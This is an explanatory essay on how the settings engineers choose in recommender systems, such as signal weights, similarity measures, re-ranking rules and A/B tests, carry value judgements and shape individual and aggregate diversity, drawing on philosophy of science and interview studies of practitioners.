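# Engineers' Values in Recommender System Settings and the Diversity of Recommendations

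## What does a recommender system do, and which parts of it do people choose?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items may be films, songs, news stories, posts, products or people to follow. YouTube's home page, the Facebook feed and Amazon's product suggestions are examples. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually works without a query, which leaves its operator much freer to decide what a person sees. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender system in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s.

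The people who build a recommender system choose what it should aim for, which records it learns from and how much each kind of click counts. These choices favour some ends over others, whether or not anyone intends them to, and one long-standing worry is that they narrow the range of things people watch, read and buy. Research on this conflicts. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which recommendations broadened what each person consumed while concentrating demand on fewer items overall, and others in which each person's consumption narrowed. The studies may disagree partly because researchers measured different things.

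### From catalogue to screen

When somebody opens a video app, the operator's moderation filters have already removed, for all users, items that break its rules. The rest of the selection process is specific to each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it as a series of stages, each of which handles fewer items than the one before.

The first step, candidate generation, narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 that the user might want. On platforms where people follow accounts, these can be mostly new posts from those accounts. On other platforms, a small, rough version of the ranking model often picks them because it is faster than the full model. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes LinkedIn's retrieval system, which cuts billions of documents to tens of thousands and scores those within a limit of about 120 milliseconds.

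A larger model then estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each candidate, such as clicking, liking, commenting or sharing. Engineers train it on logs of what people did with earlier recommendations. The industry calls these recorded actions engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as ordinary user behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Under this definition, the correlation is a belief that could be mistaken. The probabilities tend to be small. According to the Knight essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

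Several probabilities now have to become one number. Most platforms get there by weighted addition:

score = w(like) × Pr(like) + w(comment) × Pr(comment) + w(share) × Pr(share) + …

Each w is a signal weight. In a made-up example, one video has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a comment, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.6% chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment 5, the first video scores 0.06 and the second 0.05. If a comment counts 10 instead, the scores become 0.07 and 0.08, so the order flips even though the predictions haven't changed. Working systems add further terms, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news, but the weighted sum is common. X, for example, describes the final score in its For You feed as a weighted combination.

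Ranking of this kind scores each item separately, so the ten highest-scoring items can all be clips about the same scandal. Re-ranking reorders the list using a further rule that considers the items together. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author. YouTube has experimented with allowing at most n of every m videos to fall within a certain similarity distance of each other. Re-ranking also serves aims other than variety, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness and monetisation among them.

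The system shows the items that rank highest after these steps, and many of the items it scored are never shown. On the shopping app Taobao, the ranker scores hundreds of candidates per request. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a module that saves the 200 best unshown candidates from each session for reuse.

Some companies have begun to merge the stages. A generative recommender produces codes that stand for items, one at a time, much as a language model produces words. These models usually still only supply candidates to a separate ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), though a few replace the whole chain. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. That model still uses a weighted sum, predicting a separate score for each of several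 tasks and adding the scores with fixed weights.

### Embeddings and the dot product

To match people with items, a recommender system needs a way to compare them. A common method is to store an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each user and each item. The length of the list is the embedding dimension. Large systems may use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

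The first number in each embedding stands for "funny" and the second for "informative", two qualities from a toy example in the Knight essay. A user who is keen on jokes and mildly interested in learning something has the embedding (3, 1). A comedy sketch has (2, 0) and a lecture has (1, 2). The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results.

- Sketch: 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6
- Lecture: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

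The sketch ranks first. Training, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them until the dot products fit the recorded behaviour as well as they can. Videos that the same people watch end up with similar lists of numbers. The dimensions in a real model have no names, and some may not match anything a person would recognise.

The dot product can favor popular items because, according to Google's *Candidate generation overview*, a page of course material for engineers, items that appear very often in the training data tend to acquire larger numbers in their embeddings. If the lecture becomes a hit and its embedding doubles to (2, 4), its dot product with the same user rises to 10, well above the sketch's, although the lecture is no funnier than before. This is one cause of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' own tastes warrant.

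Engineers who do not want this effect can instead use the cosine, which compares the proportions between the numbers and ignores their overall size. By that measure, the sketch gets 0.95 and the lecture 0.71, whether or not the lecture's numbers are doubled. Google also offers a compromise in which size counts only to some power α, which someone has to choose between 0 and 1. The doubled lecture still scores higher than the sketch when α is one half, but lower when α is one quarter.

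### Settings and learned parameters

The numbers in the embeddings are learned parameters, which training fits to data. The power α and the embedding dimension are settings, which are values or rules that people choose. There are far more learned parameters than settings. When Netflix ran a public prize competition in 2006, it had about 18,000 videos and released ratings from half a million users. If one setting, the embedding dimension, were 50, each of those users and videos would have 50 numbers, and training would fit about 26 million learned parameters.

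The line between what people set and what software learns can shift. In 2010 Facebook's engineers decided by hand how much weight a photo should get relative to a text post. The company's later models learned such preferences from each user's behaviour, while engineers still set the weights for actions such as likes and comments by hand. Software can also search for a good value. Barlacchi and colleagues tried a grid of values for each model in their study, then fixed whichever did best on data set aside for the purpose. Thorburn and colleagues write that Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to choose signal weights that maximise one overriding metric, such as how many users come back. People still chose the grid and the metric, so they set the resulting values indirectly.

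People choose a recommender system's settings, which cover the objective, the training data and labels, the signal weights, the model size, the filters, the re-ranking rules, and the test used to decide whether a change ships.

The objective is the quantity that the system is designed to increase. YouTube ranked videos by their chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after the site had filled with clickbait thumbnails. Netflix at first predicted how many stars a user would give a film.

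People decide which records to use as training data and what each record means. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a neural network produces the score directly, without a visible sum of weighted predictions. The platform still decides what a like is worth, because its rules assign a value to each past like, post or follow, and the network learns from those labels. People also decide how far back the data go and how often to retrain the system. Much of the data record responses to earlier recommendations, so the system's output shapes its next round of training, which researchers call a feedback loop.

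Signal weights can be negative, and they can change over time. A click on "See Fewer Posts Like This" can count against a post on Instagram. Changes to the interface can also require new weights. For example, if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and each like gives the company less information.

Money and time affect the choice of model size. Yandex trained a large ranker that reads up to 8,000 past events per user, judged it too expensive to run for live requests, and used it to train a smaller model that handles them. Money and time also affect the choice of embedding dimension and the number of candidates that go forward to ranking. People also set numbers in the filters and re-ranking rules, such as the n and m in YouTube's cap or the score at which a moderation filter removes a post.

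Finally, companies test the change, usually with an A/B test, in which they try it on a small group of users and compare them with users who still have the old version. The Yandex team reported a 1.41% rise in active users. Another company might have looked at sales or survey answers. To show how measures can conflict, Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that wants more political variety. Its change makes recommendations more varied but engagement drops, and the people responsible for each number have to negotiate. If the change goes live, the team may add a guardrail, which limits how far later changes can reduce variety. Stray and colleagues conclude that whoever defines the metrics has considerable influence over what the system does.

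### Three senses of variety

A claim that recommendations have become less diverse can mean at least three things. Individual diversity is the variety of items that one user is shown or consumes. Aggregate diversity is how widely all users' recommendations or consumption, taken together, spread across the catalogue. Homogenisation means that different users' recommendations or consumption become more alike. Each has several competing formulas, but a small example doesn't need them.

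A hypothetical service has three users and six films, two in each of three genres. At first, the system shows each user the two films in their favourite genre. To add variety, an engineer then introduces a re-ranking rule that gives the second place in each list to the most popular film from another genre. Comedy 1 is the most popular film on the service, followed by Documentary 1.

| User | Before the rule | After the rule |
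|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comedy 1, Comedy 2 | Comedy 1, Documentary 1 |
| Ben | Documentary 1, Documentary 2 | Documentary 1, Comedy 1 |
| Chloe | Thriller 1, Thriller 2 | Thriller 1, Comedy 1 |

Each user now sees two genres instead of one, so individual diversity has increased for all three. But the system used to recommend all six films across the service and now recommends only three, so aggregate diversity has halved by that count. Previously, no two users shared a film. Now Ana and Ben have the same two, and Chloe shares one with each of them. The rule did what its author wanted for each person, but it also produced homogenisation.

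Removing the rule widens use of the catalogue but narrows each person's list. This fits the point in the survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) that high diversity at one level does not imply high diversity at the other. *FairMatch* (2020) gives an extreme case, a system that recommends the same ten dissimilar items to everybody. Milder versions occur in real data. In *Testing the Impact of Semantics and Structure on Recommendation Accuracy and Diversity* (2020), longer lists gave the average user more types of item on both datasets, but diversity across all users sometimes stagnated or fell.

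Aggregate diversity and homogenisation are harder to separate, because if fewer films fill everyone's lists, the lists have to overlap more. They are easier to separate in what people consume, because one person can play the same song two hundred times. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues that started from listening histories on the music site Last.fm, the top tracks gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mostly from people who already played them.

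## In what sense can a setting carry its maker's values?

A signal weight is only a number, so the claim that values enter through it needs explaining. A value judgement is a claim about what is good or desirable, or about how things ought to be. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011), in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, proposed a test for whether an algorithm contains one. Under this test, an algorithm is value-laden if two designers who have the same task and accept the same facts, but hold different value judgements, would each have a rational reason to build it differently. A program that puts words in alphabetical order is not value-laden, because any list has exactly one correct order, whatever the designers think is good.

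Kraemer and colleagues take their main example from medical imaging. To estimate how much blood a heart holds, a program counts every pixel of a scan lighter than some threshold as blood. The scan is noisy and the edge between blood and muscle is blurred, so the threshold can't be derived from first principles. A higher threshold gives a smaller estimate, which can change the diagnosis of a borderline patient. Similar thresholds decide whether a cell counts as diseased. A lenient one produces more false positives (healthy cells flagged as diseased), and a strict one produces more false negatives (diseased cells missed). Kraemer and colleagues argue that a doctor treating a patient has reason to prefer false positives, while a scientist compiling statistics on a population has reason to prefer false negatives, though neither has misread the scan.

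### The same choice in a recommender system

Recommender systems make both kinds of error. *Reducing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems through AUC-Optimal Negative Sampling* (2023) defines a false positive as an item the system recommends but the user does not like, and a false negative as an item the user likes but the system never recommends. It also counts popular and unpopular items separately, because a system can recommend popular items to people who dislike them while failing to recommend unpopular items to people who would enjoy them.

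A little arithmetic shows where the value judgement comes in. Suppose a music service estimates that a user has probability p of liking an unfamiliar song. Playing a song the user dislikes does an amount of harm c, and withholding a song the user would have liked does an amount of harm m. The expected harm of playing it is (1 − p) × c, and the expected harm of withholding it is p × m. Playing the song is therefore better whenever

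p > c / (c + m)

One designer thinks a missed discovery and a wasted suggestion are equally bad, and so sets the threshold for playing a song at a 50% chance that the user will like it. Another thinks a missed discovery is nine times as bad, and sets the threshold at 10%. If a song has a 20% chance of pleasing the user, the first designer withholds it and the second plays it, even though they agree on the 20%. More listening data might improve that estimate, but it would not settle which error is worse.

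Few recommender systems rely on a threshold this simple. The predicted probabilities tend to be small, so a threshold of one half could leave the screen almost blank. Most systems instead rank items to fill a limited number of places. Suppose a hit has a 30% chance of pleasing the user, an obscure song has a 20% chance, and there is room for one. A system that ranks by probability recommends the hit. But a designer might reason that the user will hear the hit anyway, on the radio or from friends, and count a successful obscure recommendation as worth twice as much. The obscure song then scores 0.40 against the hit's 0.30 and is recommended instead. Ranking by probability alone is equivalent to setting that multiplier to 1, which is also a judgment about what a discovery is worth.

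The two errors are also not equally easy to see. A team can count skipped songs directly from its logs, but it has to estimate how often users never hear a song they would have loved, because the logs don't record that.

The comparison with medicine has limits, because a missed tumour can kill someone while a poor song suggestion wastes a few seconds. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) makes a similar distinction among recommender systems: music streaming can be assumed to carry only acceptable risks, while recommendations about jobs or medical care may create substantial risks for some groups. The designers still disagree when the stakes are low, but their disagreement matters less.

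### Inductive risk

The argument about thresholds resembles an older one in the philosophy of science. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies the argument to machine learning. An engineer who designs seat belt buckles should demand more certainty than one who designs buckles for trouser belts. A program that detects human shapes with 70% accuracy would be tolerable for switching office lights but terrible for helping a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. Johnson concludes that there is "no such thing as accuracy neat". Somebody has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and the answer depends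 on what happens to people when the program is wrong.

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) similarly concludes that developing software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend requires tradeoffs that reflect values. Johnson discusses one such program, COMPAS, which judges in the United States use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that, outside special cases, no risk score can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have equal rates of false positives and equal rates of false negatives. All three are plausible standards of fairness, and the proof does not determine which one to give up.

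The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should never accept or reject hypotheses, but should assign them probabilities and leave the decisions to others. At first this seems to suit recommender systems, because one component estimates the chance of a like and a separate formula determines how the estimate is used. On this view, the estimate could be free of values even if the formula is not.

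Rudner had anticipated this argument. Anyone who assigns a probability of 20%, he wrote, accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and that hypothesis can be wrong too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim. Johnson allows that computers might come closer than human scientists to the ideal reasoner this defence requires, and grants the point for the sake of argument, but replies that most machine learning programs would still be value-laden because people use them to make decisions as well as to estimate probabilities. A recommender system makes such decisions every time it selects what to show. So even if Jeffrey was right, his defence covers only the prediction step, not the signal weights, filters or re-ranking rules.

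### What counts as a good recommendation?

Designers cannot weigh errors until they know what counts as an error. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that practitioners often describe their task as finding good items. That description is too broad to act on until someone specifies which options the system may choose from, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to evaluate the system's performance.

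The definition of a good recommendation differs by trade. A shop may count a recommendation as good if it leads to a purchase. A news site may want to recommend relevant stories and use clicks to estimate relevance. A hotel booking site could aim to help travellers choose well, but its designers would then need to understand travellers' goals, and success would be harder to measure. If one team at that site perfectly maximised bookings and another perfectly maximised the share of guests who were glad they came, they could still rank different hotels first, and neither ranking would be correct until somebody chose between the aims.

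### "It's just mathematics"

Engineers choose a recommender system's formulas and weights, and mathematics alone does not determine which they should prefer. In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents believed that computer programs could make decisions free from human bias. They have a point about the formulas, since a dot product multiplies and adds in the same way for every user. But a weighted sum works with whatever weights an engineer enters, and an engineer must also choose between the dot product, which can favour popular items, and the cosine, which ignores those items' larger numbers.

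Kraemer and colleagues accept that a decision aid can be value-free even though it rates one option as better than another. It only recommends what to choose if someone wants to achieve a certain aim, and designers with different ethical views would have no reason to write it differently. A recommender system would fit this description if its users chose the aim. Usually, though, the operator has chosen it in advance, and the list that users see doesn't state it.

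### "Engineers only maximise accuracy"

Engineers have to choose what a recommender system predicts, even if they say they favour nothing and only make the predictions as accurate as they can. Accurate predictions of clicks produce a different feed from accurate predictions of watch time, which is why YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 mattered.

Accuracy is also only one of the things an engineer could pursue. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023), in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, cite a chapter in a standard recommender systems handbook that lists 14 properties a designer might optimise, including accuracy, novelty, diversity, trust and privacy, and discusses how a designer may have to trade accuracy against diversity. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) lists maximising clicks or accuracy among the field's persistent defaults, along with the assumption that people's preferences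 are stable. An engineer may follow a default without noticing that there are alternatives.

Even when everyone agrees on what to predict, very different systems can be equally accurate. For example, a service might have 90 pop listeners and 10 jazz listeners. One system makes a good recommendation to 81 of the pop listeners and 9 of the jazz listeners. Another does so for all 90 pop listeners and none of the jazz listeners. Both are 90% accurate, so anyone who prefers one of them needs a reason other than overall accuracy.

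Other technical virtues can hide the same problem, and Johnson gives simplicity as an example. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have had. An engineer who chooses a simpler model because the average error barely changes takes a similar, though usually much milder, risk with users who have unusual tastes.

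Johnson also argues more generally that data are always compatible with more than one conclusion, so every learning method needs further assumptions, and choosing them brings in social and ethical values. Still, the appeal to accuracy has some merit. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some arguments of this kind too quick, because considerations of knowledge and good reasoning can motivate and justify parts of an algorithm's design. But Sterkenburg also concludes that applying those considerations inevitably introduces other value judgements. This suggests that settings differ in how directly they depend on values. For example, an engineer can justify testing a model on data held back from training purely as a way to avoid overestimating its accuracy, but it is hard to see how they could justify counting one comment as five likes in the same way.

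### "The values belong to the company, or to the users"

Engineers often work under instructions. If a manager asks for more returning users and an engineer finds the weights that achieve this, the value may belong to the company. Whose value it is matters for deciding whom to blame, but the weights favour returning users whoever wanted them. Instructions also tend to leave room for choice. Several sets of weights might raise the number of returning users by the same amount while treating little-known musicians very differently, so whoever picks among them needs another reason for the choice. The "maker" of a setting can therefore be an executive, a team or one engineer. Surveys and interviews are needed to learn what engineers themselves say they value.

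Somebody has to decide which behaviour to consult, even though a company may reply that its system merely gives users what their behaviour shows they want. Rieder and colleagues connect the company's reasoning with the economic idea of revealed preference, which treats what people do as a direct expression of what they want. In a 2019 paper, YouTube's engineers separated engagement objectives, such as clicking on a video, from satisfaction objectives, such as liking it. If a user clicks on one video and likes another, the engineers have to decide how much each action counts.

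Users could instead make the choice themselves. Kraemer and colleagues recommend this for medical software, where a switch could let doctors prefer false positives and scientists prefer false negatives. If a switch is impractical, they want designers to at least make the assumption easy to find. Milano and colleagues are more wary of such solutions in recommender systems. Controls can shift responsibility onto people who lack the time or expertise to use them, leaving skilled users better protected than others. Choosing a filter can also reveal private information, such as that a person finds certain content distressing.

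Even when listeners can change a setting, somebody at the company has to choose the default for those who never do. Listeners' controls also give musicians no say in whether the system plays their songs. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* describes values in recommender systems as standards that a stakeholder expects of the recommendation process or imposes on it. Listeners, musicians and the company can have conflicting standards, so a setting that suits one group may fail another.

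### "Nobody wanted the side effect"

If a team only wanted to make a system faster, and its recommendations became narrower as a result, it seems odd to say that the team built in narrowness as a value. Philosophers of technology address this problem by distinguishing three kinds of values. *Intended* values are the ones designers mean to serve. *Realised* values are the ones that people's actual use of the system brings about. A system has an *embodied* value if its makers designed it for that value and if, because of that design, proper use of the system promotes the value.

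| Object and possible value | Did people design it for this? | Does it promote this? | Embodied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike: safety from floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bread knife: killing | No | Only if someone misuses it | No |
| Badly designed pacemaker: well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender system: echo chambers | No | Possibly, and systematically | No |

The conclusion in the last row seems too lenient toward the designers. Dropping the requirement of intention would avoid this, but then the bread knife would embody killing, and most objects would embody every bad use that anyone finds for them. Defenders of the requirement argue instead that when a system keeps producing a harm, its designers become obliged to redesign it and can no longer excuse themselves by saying that they never meant it. On their view, until the designers act, the system fails to embody a good value that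 it ought to have. If they redesign it for variety and the new design works, it embodies variety.

The distinction also helps when a setting has opposing effects on diversity. In the six-film example, an engineer added a re-ranking rule so that Ana, Ben and Chloe would each see a second genre. The rule was meant to increase individual diversity and did, so the system embodied that value. The rule also made the three lists more alike, but the system realised that effect without embodying it.

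Kraemer and colleagues' test can count a setting as value-laden because of a side effect, even if the designers did not intend it. Suppose a team picks a small embedding dimension to save money, and later learns that this narrows what the system recommends. On the account that requires intention, the system does not embody narrowness. But once the effect is known, a designer who cares most about variety has a reason to enlarge the dimension, and one who cares most about cost has a reason to leave it alone, so the setting is value-laden by Kraemer and colleagues' test. The objection therefore answers a charge of bad intent, but it does not make the setting neutral. Designers can take the effect into account only once they know about it, so measuring variety lets a team choose the dimension with that effect in mind.

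### Values without a single maker

Rieder and colleagues think it leaves out too much to treat a value as something a person puts into a setting, as the argument has so far. In their view, a system's norms, meaning what it treats as desirable, come partly from its surroundings and take shape while it runs. What people see on YouTube depends on the ranking software, the videos others upload and how viewers behave, all of which change over time. An outsider therefore could not tell from even all of the code what the system would end up favouring.

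Engineers also inherit ideas from their field. Grundy, a book recommender from 1983, matched readers to books that people had described by hand. GroupLens, an influential system from 1994, ignored the content of items and compared users' past behaviour, on the assumption that people who agreed before would probably agree again. This method removed the need for editors to classify anything, which Rieder and colleagues think partly explains why recommender systems now have such difficulty with misinformation. They also warn that the assumption risks treating people's tastes as largely fixed. An engineer who adopts the standard method adopts that assumption too, perhaps without any opinion about it. Kraemer and colleagues describe something similar in medical software, where engineers reuse components whose specifications usually don't record how their developers traded false positives against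 false negatives.

Conditions inside a company also matter. Rieder and colleagues compared papers that YouTube's engineers published in 2010, 2016 and 2019. In the first paper, the engineers discussed diversity as an aim and held that users should understand why the system recommended a video. By 2016, diversity had disappeared from the stated objectives, while a preference for recent uploads remained prominent. The 2019 paper discussed a different problem, that heavily recommended videos tend to collect more views and therefore more recommendations. These papers are better evidence of what the engineers chose to write about than of what the company wanted, since engineers can leave an aim out of a paper and keep it in the product, and YouTube has experimented with caps on similar videos.

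When values are spread across the whole system, it is harder to tell what any one setting contributes. An A/B test can help by randomly assigning users to two versions that differ in a single weight. Because both groups draw on the same catalogue during the same weeks, a lasting difference in what they watch is probably due to the weight. This result applies to the conditions during the test. If uploaders later learn which videos the new weight favours and start making different ones, the same weight may favour something else.

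## Who chooses the settings, and what do they care about?

Engineers share the choice of settings with other people. Product managers decide what a feature is for, data scientists build and test models, and editors at some news organisations keep control of the front page. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver writes that many human decisions lie behind any algorithmic one, such as an engineer or his manager deciding which error threshold is acceptable. Most evidence of what these people care about comes from small interview studies and Seaver's fieldwork.

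### Keen listeners and everyone else

Seaver spent several years among developers of music recommender systems in the United States. He told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that the project began around 2010. In *Care and Scale*, he describes attending the field's conferences, spending time inside one of the country's more popular music recommendation companies, and interviewing people ranging from chief executives to summer interns.

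Seaver (2021), in *Seeing like an infrastructure*, found that these developers mostly distinguished listeners by avidity, meaning how enthusiastic someone is about music and how much effort they will put into finding it. Avidity displaced other ways of describing people, particularly demographic ones such as age or race. The teams were mostly white and male, but their members believed their enthusiasm for music was what set them apart from most users. Seaver argues that this belief let them claim a high cultural status and avoid talking about demographic diversity.

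Avidity was also easy to see in the data, because keen listeners leave more plays and searches in the logs than casual ones. According to Seaver, the developers wanted casual listeners to leave more traces, which helped justify collecting more and more data. One reason to leave out demography is that guessing people's taste from their age or race relies on stereotypes and requires sensitive information. But a team that compares only keen listeners with casual ones may not notice if its system works worse for older people at every level of avidity.

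Casual listeners became the main target only gradually. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Seaver said mid-1990s systems were for people who already loved music and would happily rate lots of it. Developers later turned to less enthusiastic people and tried to get them to listen more.

Seaver had expected developers to have a theory of taste and to build it into their software. His dissertation, *Computing Taste*, argued that theories of taste are embedded in recommender systems. In a later, more cautious account to CaMP Anthropology, he said he had asked everyone he interviewed why people like the music they like, and they usually laughed and said something like "Who knows?" The developers tried to build systems that assumed little about why people have their preferences. That meant any signal might be useful, so they collected as many as they could.

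Most of them also said they cared deeply about music. Seaver (2022) describes their hope that recommender systems would broaden listeners' horizons and help obscure musicians find an audience. Brian Whitman, who co-founded the music recommendation company The Echo Nest in 2005, objected to collaborative filtering, the common method that relies on users' past behaviour. He thought it neglected new and obscure music because it can't recommend a song that nobody has played. Whitman's concern for variety also served his business. As Seaver notes, his argument promoted The Echo Nest, which supplied most American streaming services until Spotify bought it in 2014.

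### What practitioners mean by variety

Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, compared practitioners and users of one Chinese platform, where people order meals, travel and entertainment from local businesses. In April and May 2021, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners: six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The practitioners put accuracy first, and one engineer explained that it "directly relates to commercial benefits". They also wanted diversity, partly because they expected bored users to leave.

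Almost all the users wanted more unfamiliar suggestions, and some ranked this above accuracy. One complained that the system "only leads me to eat what I have eaten". But users who already saw several categories sometimes found the list messy, and one said that irrelevant categories were pushing him to leave the platform. These users wanted unfamiliar things that they might order, which are harder to provide than more categories. The researchers recruited partly through chat groups devoted to such platforms, so their sample may over-represent heavy users, who would tire of the same restaurants sooner.

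Even organisations with a public mission disagree about what diversity is. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 people at three Dutch public service media organisations: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. The interviews took place between December 2022 and March 2023. Each person was also asked to choose a diverse set of five from 15 items that were, or could have been, in their organisation's catalogue. All but one talked about balancing categories and topics, but the interviewees also had many other ideas about what diversity means.

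| What "diverse" could mean | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Items differ from each other | Entertainment alongside information |
| A single item contains several viewpoints | A political programme with guests from most major parties |
| Items go beyond the user's habits | Someone who believes one thing also meets a slightly different view |
| Items meet unusual needs | Help for people who have difficulty reading |
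| The selection mirrors society | Parties appear roughly in proportion to their share of government |
| The selection counteracts society's imbalances | The library makes up for a catalogue with many white American male authors |

Some of these ideas conflict. For example, a selection that mirrors society will reproduce imbalances that somebody else wants to correct. At the broadcaster, one interviewee associated diversity with personalisation, because "we don't want people to all get the same thing recommended", and pluralism with seeing a topic from different perspectives. The interviewee said colleagues tended to mix the two up. Diversity in this sense is meant to avoid homogenisation, while pluralism concerns what each individual sees. The two can conflict, as in the six-film example, so colleagues who all say they want diversity may need opposite settings.

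The exercise probably influenced the answers, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge, because people were less likely to mention politics if their list had no political items. Nine of the 12 interviewees were men and 11 were white. These limits make the study a poor guide to which kinds of diversity matter most, but they do little to weaken its finding that people disagree.

People's jobs may explain part of the disagreement. Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021), in *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, interviewed 17 people at two newspapers, *Het Financieele Dagblad* in the Netherlands and *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in Switzerland, in 2018 and 2019. Each interviewee chose from 34 cards, each naming a value such as objectivity or privacy. The journalists worried that personalisation would stop readers from seeing important topics that didn't naturally interest them. Data scientists, product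 managers and user-experience researchers put more weight on personal relevance, which they saw as the purpose of the system, and some thought a newspaper could offer both relevance and breadth. However, all seven journalists worked at the Dutch paper, so the contrast could partly reflect differences between the newspapers.

### How a view becomes a setting

A personal view is more likely to become a setting if someone can express it as a number. An engineer at the Chinese platform described a re-ranking rule that guarantees at least three categories in the top ten results. The people Chen and colleagues interviewed also valued novelty, but they had no agreed way to measure it, so they put off trying to improve it directly. According to *Recommenders with values*, the BBC team had no clearly defined function to optimise because public service values are so hard to measure.

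The Dutch broadcaster collects data on diversity by asking users every day to rate programmes they have watched recently, for example on whether they included certain population groups or several perspectives. It combines the answers into a "public value score", which its algorithm balances against personal relevance. Other ideas about diversity are harder to turn into data. The three organisations often knew nothing about an author's or guest's background beyond a name, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues point out that collecting such details, or matching them to users, would raise privacy problems. Categories may be so popular as a measure of variety partly because a catalogue usually lists them already.

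When engineers turn a view into a proposed change, the change has to pass tests. At the Chinese platform, engineers first run a new model on old records and measure how well it places items that users liked above items they disliked. Models that do well enough go on to a live test, and the company uses click and purchase rates to decide whether to release them. The first test can penalise a model that suggests unfamiliar restaurants, because the records don't show whether people would have liked places they never saw.

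The live test does show people new places, but it can miss benefits that appear after it ends. One user told Chen and colleagues that she might notice something new, remember it and try it only when she next wanted a change. In a made-up example, a delivery service tests a rule that gives unfamiliar restaurants three of the top ten places. Over two weeks, a million customers with the old ranking place 500,000 orders, and a million with the new rule place 490,000. Over the next two months, the second group would place 15,000 extra orders at restaurants it had noticed during the test. The rule would gain 5,000 orders in total, but the team sees a 2% loss after two weeks and rejects it. This can happen even if no one on the team dislikes variety. A longer test would detect the gain, but it would delay every other decision that depends on the result.

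Team targets affect which changes people propose. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 machine learning practitioners over three weeks in 2022. They worked at seven technology companies that each served more than a billion customers a year. The interviews were about fairness, which overlaps with variety. For example, one practitioner's list of problems included the "rich gets richer" loop, in which popular items keep gaining exposure. All 11 were personally interested in fairness but spent 10% of their time or less on it. One wanted more time for it but understood why the organisation preferred work on "important" metrics.

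The companies had fairness teams, but these usually joined a project only after the model had gone live, and most practitioners could decide whether to follow their advice. They normally agreed to remove a single input, but changes that needed a lot of work required a wider discussion. Legal teams had more influence. They joined at the start, when engineers were requesting data, and their refusals were clear. Yan and colleagues suggest involving fairness teams earlier too. Their findings also suggest that a value's effect on a system depends on both how many people hold it and whether anyone has the authority to insist on it.

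Research at smaller organisations suggests the same. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch online news platform. They found a tendency to favour technical work that fitted immediate business goals, for practical reasons and without ill intent. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* cites research in which practitioners also had little leeway to consult widely. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts from academia and industry about such business constraints, which they think earlier proposals for evaluating fairness often overlook.

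Computing budgets can rule out a change before anyone tests it, and cost kept Yandex's largest ranker from handling live requests. An engineer who wants to remove near-duplicates by comparing the items in a list has to find time for those comparisons while the user waits. The company has to decide whether the extra variety is worth slower pages, more servers or a smaller model elsewhere in the system.

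Sometimes nobody chooses the settings afresh. The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed usually started with fairness metrics from earlier projects, then wrote more than five new ones in a typical project. About half had trouble reusing old metrics because their colleagues had left code and comments but little explanation. Newspapers may also buy finished products, which Bastian and colleagues report makes it harder for journalists to apply their own standards. *A Balancing Act* (2025), based on interviews with 36 media professionals in Switzerland and the Netherlands, found that news organisations both follow the example of others and try to differ from them.

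### Do stated values change the recommendations?

An interview can show that an engineer cares about variety and wrote a rule to promote it, but not whether the rule changed anyone's recommendations. For example, the guarantee of three categories in the top ten would rarely take effect if most lists already contained four, but would change most of them if they contained only one. To find out, someone would have to compare the lists the system produces with and without the rule.

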